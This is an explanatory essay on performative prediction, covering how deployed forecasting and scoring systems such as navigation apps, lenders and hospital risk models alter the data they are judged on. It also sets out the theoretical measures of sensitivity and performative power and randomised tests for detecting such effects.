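# Measuring how strongly a deployed AI system changes the population it is evaluated on

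## How a deployed system changes the people it is tested on

A navigation app forecasts how busy each road will be and directs drivers towards the roads it expects to be clear. If enough drivers follow the directions, those roads fill up and the forecast turns out wrong. People also act on video rankings, credit scores and hospital risk scores, and their actions become the data the operator later uses to judge the system. Measuring the size of this influence takes different methods from measuring the system's accuracy.

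A deployed system can influence a great many people. Drivers cover more than a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps, according to *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020), an account by one of the app's product managers. Google combines the usual speeds on a road with live location data to predict how traffic will develop during the trip, and offers a lower-traffic route where it expects a jam.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies commuters who choose between two identical roads, where a road carrying a share *s* of all drivers takes 20 + 80*s* minutes. Suppose that last month 30 per cent of drivers took road B, so the trip took 44 minutes there and 76 on road A. A model that forecasts 44 minutes for road B makes no error on last month's records. Now the company shows the forecast to everyone, and drivers switch until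 60 per cent of them are on road B. The trip there takes 68 minutes, so the forecast is 24 minutes too low, and road B has become the slower road. The model has not changed, but drivers now respond to its forecasts, which they had not seen when last month's records were collected.

For more than half a day in March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed. Many drivers left the motorway to look for detours, and rush-hour traffic in the city was badly disrupted, according to the City of Wiesbaden's press release *False Report Circulated for Hours*. Because the motorway was open, only the false report can have diverted them. The episode is good evidence that the display influenced drivers, but it gives little indication of how many, since the city gave no count of the diverted cars.

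### Predictions that make themselves true or false

Performativity is the causal influence of a prediction, ranking or score on the thing it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates how this influence can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A forecast of a clear road is self-negating because drivers who believe it fill the road.

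*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient then dies, the estimate looks correct. Other models estimate the chance that a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital. A high estimate can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, and the estimate then looks wrong. A hospital that judged both models by accuracy alone would rate the mortality model highly and might scrap the readmission model, even if only the readmission model helped patients.

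The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and in 1948 illustrated it with a bank run, in which depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* reproduces Henshel's later classification of how such reactions affect a forecast's accuracy. Self-negating reactions always lower it. Self-fulfilling reactions raise it when the forecast is about direction or rank order, but may raise or lower it when the forecast is an exact number, because people can overshoot. For example, if a central bank predicts higher inflation, workers may ask for higher wages and firms may raise prices until inflation passes the published figure. One therefore cannot tell from an accuracy score whether a prediction influenced anything.

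### Whether a published forecast can be right

Economists encountered this problem long before recommender systems existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, published a book arguing that economic forecasting as his contemporaries practised it was impossible. Any widely accepted forecast, he wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (translation quoted in Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes trying to outguess Professor Moriarty while Moriarty tries to outguess him. If a forecaster corrects a forecast for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the corrected forecast too, so the corrections never end.

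Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, and Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one, which people can react to, and asked whether a public prediction could come true despite their reactions.

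Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a one-dimensional argument that a forecast can be correct even when publishing it changes the outcome. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both between 0 and 1, and let the response function R give the outcome that each forecast causes, so that y = R(ŷ). A public forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. On a graph of R with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, the correct forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal y = ŷ. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, since R(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it, since R(1) cannot exceed 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication.

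If the share of drivers who choose road B in the two-road example is R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ, a forecast of 30 per cent brings 70 per cent of drivers to the road. Correcting the forecast to 70 per cent brings 30 per cent, and the corrections can go on for ever, as Morgenstern feared. But a forecast of 50 per cent brings exactly 50 per cent. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) says that a critic misread the theorem as requiring the corrections to converge, when it requires only a continuous response. Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast: if every driver takes road B when the forecast is below 50 per cent and avoids it otherwise, the share jumps from 100 per cent to zero and never matches the forecast.

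The theorem is weaker than it may seem. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only that in most cases of self-defeating prediction at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually". To find it, forecasters must know R, including how far people will believe them, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that they may never learn R. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a market model with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Delay is a further problem. In the traffic model of *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021), drivers choose routes using outdated information, and once the delay exceeds a critical length, traffic swings between routes more and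 more widely.

R also does not carry over from one population to another, so a forecast based on one group's response can be badly wrong for another. Ezaki and his colleagues told players which road had been emptier the day before and warned that many drivers would probably switch to it. In groups of fifty software agents running on the same GPT language model, only about 4 per cent took the emptier road. The warning had deterred the agents from making the switch it predicted, and the average trip took about 95 minutes. In six groups of twenty people who received the same message, about half took the emptier road and the average trip took 62 minutes. Agents running on two other families of language model shifted in the same direction as the GPT agents, but their travel times rose by only 3 to 5 minutes.

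A forecast can change what people do even if it comes true. In the example with R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ, suppose that 30 per cent of drivers would have taken road B if no forecast had been published. The forecast of 50 per cent is exactly right, but it has also moved a fifth of all drivers onto road B.

### Four ways the evaluation data can change

In the 1954 work, one public prediction changes one total. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a machine-learning system makes a separate prediction for each person from recorded facts about them, called features, such as age, income or symptoms, and that both the features and the outcome can change in response. The set of people in the data can also change, as can the rule for recording outcomes.

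People may respond to a deployed system by changing their behaviour, which changes the features the model uses. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care after discharge and so exaggerates symptoms in the discharge interview. The exaggeration changes the model's input data but not the patient's health.

In other cases, the system changes the outcome but not the features. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, and the larger repayments may then cause the default. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) studies this effect, called outcome performativity.

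A system can also change which people it is tested on, even if each person behaves as before. In another example from Fybish and Susnjak, when a hospital introduces a predictive triage system, the mix of arriving patients may change while the link between a given symptom and a given disease stays the same.

Finally, a deployed system can change the recorded data without changing the people. A bank sees repayments only from the applicants it approved, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants would default if they got a loan, and that the bank lends to the 60 with the best scores, of whom 6 default. The recorded default rate is 10 per cent, whereas lending to everyone would have produced 20 per cent, even though no applicant has behaved differently. An analyst who attributed the lower rate to the system's influence on borrowers would actually be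 measuring the effect of the bank's selection of applicants.

One deployment can cause several of these changes at once. A higher interest rate may push some borrowers into default and deter others from applying, and the bank will have no repayment data for the applicants it rejected.

### Change that would have happened anyway

Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Fybish and Susnjak give the ageing of a hospital's patients as an example. Lau reports a much faster change in early 2020, when lockdowns began, traffic worldwide fell by up to half, and earlier traffic patterns became a poor guide to current traffic. Machine-learning researchers call any such change in the data "drift". The theory of performative prediction isolates the part that deployment causes. It uses a function called the distribution map, which assigns to each model the data that would result from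 deploying it.

Google adjusted its traffic forecasts for the lockdowns by favouring patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones. This is a sensible way to repair a forecast, but it works whatever caused the change. If the app itself had diverted the traffic, the forecasts would have recovered just as well. An operator can therefore retrain a model for years and keep its accuracy high without ever learning how much of the drift the system caused. Comparing data from before and after a launch does not solve this, because other things usually change over the same period. The useful comparison is between the population with the system and the same population, over the same period, without it.

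### The terms of a causal comparison

A driver near Wiesbaden has two possible lengths for the same trip on the same morning, Y(1) if the app shows the motorway as closed and Y(0) if it shows the motorway as open. These are potential outcomes, meaning what a person would do or experience under a given version of the system, whether or not anyone deployed it. Only one of the two occurs, so nobody can observe the effect on a single driver, Y(1) − Y(0). The average treatment effect is the mean of that difference over all drivers. Researchers can estimate it without knowing any individual difference if they can find two groups that would have had the same average trip length under the same display.

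A randomised experiment assigns people to versions at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and the effects of a lockdown or a holiday cancel out when the groups are compared. *Actions Have Consequences* applies this method to predictions by assigning them to cases at random and testing whether the outcomes that follow have different distributions. Random predictions don't require a model, so researchers can run the test while they are still collecting labels, before they train or deploy anything. Comparing whole distributions can detect effects that don't change the average, as when a prediction lengthens half the trips and shortens the other half by the same amount. In some settings, however, the test needs more cases than anyone could practically collect.

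In a natural experiment, an outside event assigns people to conditions. The false closure of the A3 is a candidate, because the error was unrelated to the state of the road. It would still need a fair comparison, such as traffic at the same hours on other Tuesdays. An ordinary day would be an unfair comparison for an earlier error. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country were closed* reports that in May 2025 Google Maps wrongly showed motorways across Germany as closed, and drivers looking for other routes caused jams. This happened during a busy public holiday, so the comparison would count holiday traffic as part of the error's effect.

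Both kinds of experiment can give biased estimates when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, which statisticians call interference. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome and randomly assigned vehicles either to follow a navigation service or to find their own way. The vehicles without the service still met traffic that the service had redirected, so the difference between the two groups understates the service's effect. Comparing whole simulated cities at different levels of adoption avoids this problem. When every vehicle followed the service, the number of road segments in use fell by about 4 to 14 per cent, depending on the city and the service.

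Interference can also make a small trial show the opposite of the effect at full adoption. In heavy traffic in Rome, Bing Maps' routes reduced carbon dioxide emissions most when 20 per cent of vehicles followed them, but at high adoption they raised emissions by up to 9 per cent compared with no adoption. Ezaki and colleagues found a similar reversal in groups of twenty GPT agents. When the agents received only the previous day's travel times and no warnings, the average trip took 71 minutes. Warning five of the agents cut it to 65, and warning all twenty raised it to 95. A company that tried the warning on a quarter of its users would have concluded that it relieved congestion. The usual remedy is to give everyone in a group the same treatment and compare groups, but this reduces precision. The twelve all-human groups in the same study, for example, contained 240 people but provide only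 twelve independent observations.

An experiment measures the effect of one action, but an operator can usually choose among many. Let Δ(a) be the size of the average change that action a causes, measured from the current state. The largest Δ among the available actions is at least as large as the Δ of the tested action. The true effect of any tested action is therefore a lower bound on the effect of the strongest one, though a noisy estimate may be too high. An operator's performative power, one of the quantities that theorists have proposed, is a maximum of this kind. The bound can be very loose. Fifty GPT agents who were told only which road had been emptier took 64 minutes on average. The average rose to 71 minutes when the two roads' travel times replaced that tip, to 95 when the warning was added to the tip, and to 96 when the agents received no report. An auditor who saw only the first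 of these changes would have measured an effect of 7 minutes, when the operator could have caused one of 32.

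## What theory says should be measured

Theorists have proposed two measures of influence that cover every version of a system the operator might deploy. The first, sensitivity, comes from work on whether a model stops changing when its operator keeps retraining it. The second, performative power, comes from work on competition between digital platforms.

### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed with *Performative Prediction* (2020). They describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A record z holds one person's features x and outcome y. The distribution map D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of records that results from deploying that model. If an app's only parameter is its forecast θ for one road, D(θ) describes the trips drivers make after seeing that forecast.

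The map from deployed model to data leaves out changes that deployment did not cause, and it does not depend on what happened before. Deploying the same model in two different years must therefore produce the same data, so the map cannot represent drivers who lose trust in an app after a month of bad forecasts.

The map D(θ) also does not specify how long people take to respond. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that traffic probably settles within hours of new route advice, while loan applicants may need years to learn how best to respond to a lender's model. Anyone who collects data too early will measure a population that has not yet reached D(θ). Some later models therefore let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on θ.

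### Sensitivity

Perdomo and colleagues measure how far the data move with the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand spread along a line, with more sand where there are more records, this is the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one heap into the other. For a set of trip times, the distance is three minutes if every trip takes three minutes longer, or if half the trips take six minutes longer and the rest stay the same.

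A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of parameter settings θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where W₁ is the earth mover's distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. The sensitivity is the smallest ε for which this holds, in other words the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the parameters. If ε is zero, deployment has no effect on the data.

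Suppose a model publishes a single number θ, and the average outcome is then 10 + 0.5θ. Deploying θ = 10 gives an average of 15, and deploying θ = 12 gives 16, so the average moves by 1 when the parameter moves by 2. The earth mover's distance is at least the difference between the averages, so ε is at least 0.5. It is exactly 0.5 if the same formula holds for every θ and the spread of outcomes around the average never changes. Two deployments can't establish that, because people might respond more strongly to forecasts nobody has tried.

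### When retraining settles down

An operator who retrains fits a new model to the data that the last model's deployment produced. Suppose the loss, or penalty, for forecasting θ when the outcome is z is ½(z − θ)². The best-fitting θ is then the average of the data. An operator who starts by deploying a forecast of 10 sees an average of 15 and deploys 15 next. With further retraining, the average rises to 17.5, then 18.75, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 produces an average of 20, so retraining no longer changes the model. The model is then performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

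Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if ε is less than γ/β. The constant γ is the least amount by which the slope of the loss rises when the parameter increases by one unit. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version of the theorem, β is the most that this slope can change when a record moves by one unit. A given shift in the data can move the best-fitting model further when β is large or γ is small. For the loss ½(z − θ)², the slope is θ − z, which changes by one when either θ or z changes by one, so γ and β are both 1. The limit on ε is therefore 1, and a sensitivity of 0.5 is below it.

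The proof compares two starting models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data D(θ).

1. On the data from φ, the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit there.
2. The data from θ lie at most ε‖θ − φ‖ away. On those data, the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
3. The best fit to the data from θ is G(θ). Because the loss curves by at least γ, the slope at G(φ) must be at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.

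Combining the last two steps gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most that factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model. In the example, the factor is 0.5, and the distance to the stable model, 20, falls from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25.

At or above the limit, retraining can fail to reach a stable model even when one exists. For example, the drivers' response of 1 − ŷ has a sensitivity of exactly 1, and it kept the forecast swinging between 30 and 70 per cent.

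Whether retraining settles depends on the shape of the loss as well as the population's response. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is proportional to yθ, and so linear in θ, with θ confined between −1 and 1. If the outcome y equals εθ, retraining makes θ jump between 1 and −1 however small ε is, unless θ starts at exactly zero. An operator's models may therefore keep changing even if they have very little influence on people, and a model that has stopped changing may still have a lot. In the first example, the stable forecast of 20 produces an average outcome of 20, whereas a forecast of zero would have produced 10.

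### Decision thresholds and the limits of guarantees

Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in the model can move a pupil across the cutoff and substantially change that pupil's prospects. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such rules commonly make the distribution map jump, which violates an assumption of the retraining theorem. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast θ is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5001 produce outcomes that differ by 1, a shift of 10,000 per unit of θ. Closer pairs across the jump give larger ratios, so no finite ε bounds them, and the example has no stable model.

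However, a cutoff doesn't always have this effect on a whole population. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) models a bank that lends to everyone whose score is above a threshold, where getting a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying. Moving the threshold affects only the applicants between its old and new positions. If scores are spread out, a small move affects few people and the data change smoothly. The sensitivity is at most the effect of a loan multiplied by the greatest density of applicants at any score. The map jumps only if a sizeable group share the same score, so that the threshold passes them all at once.

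Farina and Perdomo handle jumps in the population's response by letting the operator choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. In their example, an operator could deploy a forecast of 0.5 half the time and one just above it the other half. Half the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, so no single forecast can beat one of about 0.5. They prove that "no-regret" learning methods, a broad family whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, yield nearly stable mixtures however the population responds. Since this holds whether the population responds strongly or barely at all, an auditor can't infer weak influence from a stable mixture.

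Strong influence limits what an operator can promise about its forecasts. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast, and guarantees that the set contains the true outcome at a stated rate, called the coverage, such as 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee normally requires new cases to come from the same source as the data used to set it up, and deployment can break that condition. Mahrous and Di Pietro ask what guarantee is possible once a model has become stable. They use a different measure of sensitivity, based on the largest change in the probability of any event. Once this sensitivity reaches 1, no method can guarantee both the stated coverage and an informative set in every such population. Below 1, the data needed grow in proportion to 1/(1 − sensitivity)², so a sensitivity of 0.5 requires four times as much data as a sensitivity of 0, and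 0.9 requires a hundred times as much.

This is a worst-case result. A system with a sensitivity above 1 may still have accurate prediction sets, but its operator could not guarantee that from the sensitivity alone.

### Learning and steering

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data that it would itself produce. The performative risk PR(θ) is the average loss of model θ on D(θ), and a performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. In the example where the average outcome is 10 + 0.5θ, the stable and optimal forecasts are both 20. They differ when forecasts can make outcomes easier to predict.

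Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. A visible feature x is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, θ is 0.25 for the stable model and about 0.33 for the optimal one.

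When x is 1, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 75 per cent, and heads comes up 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83 per cent, and heads comes up 77 per cent of the time. Its forecast is more than six points too high, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833 against 0.1875. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate forecast adds to it.

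Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two effects. Let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. Then for any earlier model φ,

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

An operator lowers the first term by learning, which means fitting the patterns in data it already has. The bracket is the effect of steering, the change in loss from moving the population. If the operator of the coin model replaces 0.25 with 0.33, the first term rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so the new model looks worse on existing records. Steering then reduces the loss by 0.0111.

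A company can steer people without planning to influence them. If it tests several versions on users and keeps the one with the best results, it is choosing by performance after deployment, which includes any gain from changing people. The same split applies to clicks, revenue or any other objective.

If the sensitivity ε is low, a model can do little to steer the population. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. The optimum can still be hard to find, because the performative risk can be non-convex even when retraining converges, and a search by small improvements can then stop at a poor model.

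### Performative power

Sensitivity describes all pairs of models, including many that no operator would deploy. Hardt and colleagues instead start from the current situation and ask how far the operator could move people from it. They define performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- U is the set of participants, such as the viewers of a video site or the people who make the videos, and |U| is their number.
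- z(u) is participant u's data under the current system, for example the minutes per day that u spends watching news.
- F is the action set, the alternative algorithms or displays that the operator is assumed able to deploy, and f is one of them.
- z_f(u) is the potential outcome for u, the data u would have if the operator took action f.
- dist is the chosen way of measuring the difference between two records, here the difference in minutes.
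- E averages over chance variation in a person's behaviour, and the sum divided by |U| averages over people.
- "sup", short for supremum, picks out the action with the largest average. If no action quite attains the largest value, it is the value that the actions approach.

Suppose one viewer watches 10 minutes of news a day and another watches 50, and a new ranking makes them swap viewing times. Each person's viewing changes by 40 minutes, so the action counts as 40 towards performative power. The distribution stays the same, because one person still watches 10 minutes and one watches 50, so the earth mover's distance is zero. The average treatment effect is also zero, because the rise and the fall cancel out.

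Individual effects are unobservable, so even a perfect randomised experiment reveals only the distribution of outcomes under each system. An auditor who compared those distributions would find no effect on the two viewers. In general, the size of the average treatment effect is at most the earth mover's distance between the distributions, which is at most the average individual change. An experiment can estimate the first two quantities, but they are only lower bounds on the third, which is the change that performative power counts.

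The last of those inequalities also limits what an operator can gain by steering. Pairing each person with themselves is one way of moving the sand from the old heap to the new one, though perhaps not the cheapest. Any action in the set therefore moves the distribution by at most P, and the distributions from any two actions lie at most 2P apart. The loss changes by at most L for each unit the data move. Now compare a model trained on the records from some past deployment with the performatively optimal model. The comparison involves two shifts, one from the old records to the data that the trained model produces and one from the old records to the data that the optimal model produces. Each contributes at most 2LP, so

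PR(trained model) ≤ PR(optimal model) + 4LP

An operator with little performative power can therefore do almost as well by ordinary learning as by steering. An operator with high performative power can move people but may gain little from doing so, because the bound can be very loose. Suppose the operator of the coin model has deployed 0.25 and may choose any θ from 0 to 0.5. No choice changes the chance of heads by more than 0.05, so P is 0.05 if the forecast changes the outcome of no more tosses than it must. L is 1. The bound on the gain from steering is then 0.2, but the true gain is about 0.004. High performative power also doesn't imply that steering would harm anyone, which Hardt and colleagues treat as a separate question.

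### What each measure depends on

The value of ε depends on the units of the parameters. If the model that produces an average of 10 + 0.5θ minutes stores θ in hours instead, the same forecasts lead to the same behaviour. But one unit of θ now moves the average by 30 minutes, so ε rises from 0.5 to 30. The limit γ/β also rises, from 1 to 60, so εβ/γ is still 0.5 and retraining converges exactly as fast as before. The ratio εβ/γ therefore carries information that ε alone does not, and a table ranking different companies' systems by ε would be meaningless.

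One remedy is to define the map on predictions, as *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) does. Two sets of parameters that give the same prediction for every input must then produce the same data. This fits most real cases better. Drivers, for example, respond to a forecast and never see the parameters behind it.

*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) keeps the distance between parameters but replaces the earth mover's distance with a comparison of the prediction errors that one model makes on data from two deployments. An operator can calculate these errors from samples. Retraining converges if εC is below 1, where C is the weight the operator gives to errors during training. The measure is convenient for an operator who wants a stable model but less useful to an auditor, because people's behaviour can change a great deal without changing those errors.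 An operator can also meet the convergence condition by lowering C, even if the population responds as strongly as before.

Performative power does not depend on how the operator stores its parameters, but it does depend on the choice of action set and metric. A video site that may only swap neighbouring items in its ranking has less power than an otherwise identical site that may remove a channel. If z records only total viewing time, the metric will miss a viewer's switch from news to an equal amount of sport. For people who make videos, the metric could measure how much their videos change or how much money and effort the changes took. Hardt and colleagues leave these choices to the investigator, so two investigators can get different answers about the same company without either making a mistake.

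An effect can also be large by one measure but not by the other. In Farina and Perdomo's example, where the outcome jumps from 1 to 0, the sensitivity is infinite but performative power cannot exceed 1, because no outcome can change by more than that. Sensitivity is a rate of change that determines whether retraining is safe, while performative power measures how far an operator could move people.

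### Competition and outside options

Hardt and colleagues tested their definition against economic intuition in a model where people change their features to get a favourable decision, such as by spending money to improve a credit score. The model assumes that people know the rule and respond rationally, and that the changes do not affect whether they would repay. Let v be the value of being accepted minus the value of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is better. In this model, nobody spends more than v on changing their features.

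If the metric is the cost of a change, a single firm's performative power is at most 2v, where v is how much more its service is worth to a person than the next best option. The factor of 2 arises because a person might spend v moving in one direction under the current rule and v moving in another under a new rule, so the two outcomes can be up to 2v apart. If a loan is worth £100 to an applicant and the next best offer is worth £60, v is £40 and the bound is £80. Better outside options lower the bound, and if the alternative is as good as the firm's service, even a monopolist has no performative power.

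A firm that applies one rule to everyone rarely reaches the maximum power that people's willingness to change would allow. An applicant far below the threshold gives up, and one far above it has no need to change. A firm that can identify every person and personalise the rule without restriction can reach that maximum, because it can make everyone change as much as they are willing to. The result assumes that the firm knows how difficult each change is for each person, so it describes a limit that real firms may only approach.

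Steering can leave the people steered worse off. Suppose applicants differ in one score, raising it by a point takes one unit of effort, and a loan is worth v units of effort to each applicant. A lender who ignores their reaction sets the threshold at the score where repayment and default are equally likely. A lender who anticipates it raises the threshold by v points and accepts exactly the people who would have qualified if nobody could adapt. But an applicant who started at the old threshold must now put in v units of effort to get the loan, and so gains nothing from it overall.

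Performative power can fall to zero when two firms compete. This result assumes that the firms offer perfect substitutes, that each uses a threshold on a single feature, and that participants always go to the firm that is better for them. It also assumes an equilibrium in which both firms use the same threshold and neither gains by changing it alone. If one firm raises its threshold, its customers move to the other, whose threshold has not changed, so nobody's features change. Lowering the threshold would change people's behaviour, but the firm would lose money, and the result covers only actions that do not make a loss. A firm could still have power if it were willing to lose money for a time or if its customers found it hard to leave.

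Firms that have little power individually can still have a lot of influence together. Hardt and colleagues consider a market in which each participant picks one of C firms at random and all the firms have the same objective. Each firm then has 1/C of a monopolist's power. As the number of firms grows, the market approaches a performatively stable model, in which every firm simply fits the data it sees. If the firms collude, they have the monopolist's full power and can steer the population to the performatively optimal model. An auditor who tested one of ten such firms would find a tenth of the influence that all ten could exert together.

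### Assumed and simulated values

Almost none of this work includes a measured value of ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Researchers usually write down a formula for the population's response or add a simulated response to a real dataset. Perdomo and colleagues simulated responses using credit records. Each simulated applicant shifted the features that people can manipulate by an amount proportional to the model's weights and to ε, which the researchers chose. Such experiments can test whether retraining converges at a given sensitivity, but they provide no evidence about how sensitive real applicants are.

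Kehrenberg and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Recorded data would cover only the models that someone had deployed, which probably would not include the stable or optimal one. The data would also be specific to one model design, since the same parameters mean something different in another design. And deploying a series of different models on borrowers or patients could be very expensive or unethical.

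There is also a logical obstacle to checking the retraining theorem's condition that ε is below a limit. Because ε is a maximum over all pairs of models, comparing real deployments can show that it is at least 0.5, for example, but without further assumptions no number of comparisons can show that it is at most 0.5. An auditor could therefore use such data to prove that a system fails the condition, but not to prove that it meets the condition.

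Performative power is also a maximum, but here an investigator often needs only a lower bound, which one well-measured action provides. Hardt and colleagues obtained a first such bound from published data on how an advert's position affects clicks.

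## Tests that randomise or record predictions

The smallest action an operator can take is to change the prediction for one person. The operator's records contain many people with high scores and many with low ones, but comparing their outcomes does not necessarily show the effect of such a change. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, for example, labelled pupils as at low, moderate or high risk of not finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk pupils.

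The system tended to give the high-risk label to pupils who missed lessons or had low test scores, and they would have graduated less often even if nobody had read the label. That gap therefore doesn't show that the warnings did harm. The better a risk model sorts people by their prospects, the more the groups differ before anyone acts on the scores, and the less we can learn about the scores' influence by comparing them.

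### Randomising the prediction

Assigning predictions at random avoids this problem. The test that Gower-Winter and Krempl propose in *Actions Have Consequences* is for a prediction and an outcome that can each take two values:

1. For each new case, toss a fair coin to choose the prediction, ignoring everything known about the case.
2. Let people act on the prediction, and wait for the outcome.
3. Count how many cases in each group had the outcome.
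4. Compute the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far these counts are from what one would expect if the outcome were equally common in both groups.
5. Conclude that predictions influence outcomes if the statistic exceeds a critical value. For a test at the 5 per cent level, which gives a false alarm about one time in twenty when there is no effect, that value is 3.841.

Suppose the outcome occurs at rate a after one prediction and at rate b after the other. With N cases in each group, the average counts give a chi-squared statistic of 2N(a − b)² / [2(a + b) − (a + b)²]. Setting this equal to 3.841 and solving for N gives the formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

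N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

If 10 per cent of borrowers default after a favourable prediction and 20 per cent after an unfavourable one, the fraction is 0.51/0.02, or 25.5, and N is about 98. If the rates are 10 and 12 per cent, the effect is one-fifth as large, the fraction is 0.3916/0.0008, or 489.5, and N is about 1,880, which is about nineteen times as many people.

Gower-Winter and Krempl present N as the minimum for detecting an effect reliably, but at that size the test detects it only about half the time. With 98 people per group, the result is significant only if the observed rates differ by about 10 points or more. The true difference is also 10 points, so the observed difference falls below that about as often as above it. An 80 per cent chance of detection (80 per cent power) requires replacing 3.841 with about 7.85. The first case then needs about 200 people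 per group and the second about 3,840.

Randomising predictions can require less data than monitoring a deployed model. Adam and colleagues proposed monitoring whether a model's true positive rate, the share of real positives that it identifies, changes after deployment. Gower-Winter and Krempl rebuilt that method from its published description and tested it on simulated data in which a prediction affects the outcome only if it is wrong. An accurate model makes few errors, so it affected few outcomes. Random predictions are wrong much more often, and they gave higher and steadier detection rates with a tenth of the data.

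### Effects too small to find

However many cases a test uses, some effects will be too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of rates at which N, the number of cases needed to tell the rates apart, exceeds the number available. If each group has 1,000 cases and the rate after one prediction is 10 per cent, the region includes every rate after the other prediction between 10 and about 12.8 per cent. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were too few to distinguish nearly equal rates.

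They suggest that if the effect may be this subtle and tests are costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model unless some other method can detect the effect. That seems too strict as a general rule. A large test that finds no effect shows that the average effect is probably small, and whether a small effect is tolerable depends on the outcome. Two extra points matter far more on a death rate than on a click rate.

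For a real example, they used the Open Bandits dataset from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. In part of the data, the site had chosen at random whether a recommended item appeared on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. The researchers dropped the centre position, treated left or right as the prediction and took a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was tiny, with a phi coefficient of 0.004 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The researchers detected it in 9 per cent of random samples of 10,000 records from the men's data and in 52 per cent of samples of 100,000.

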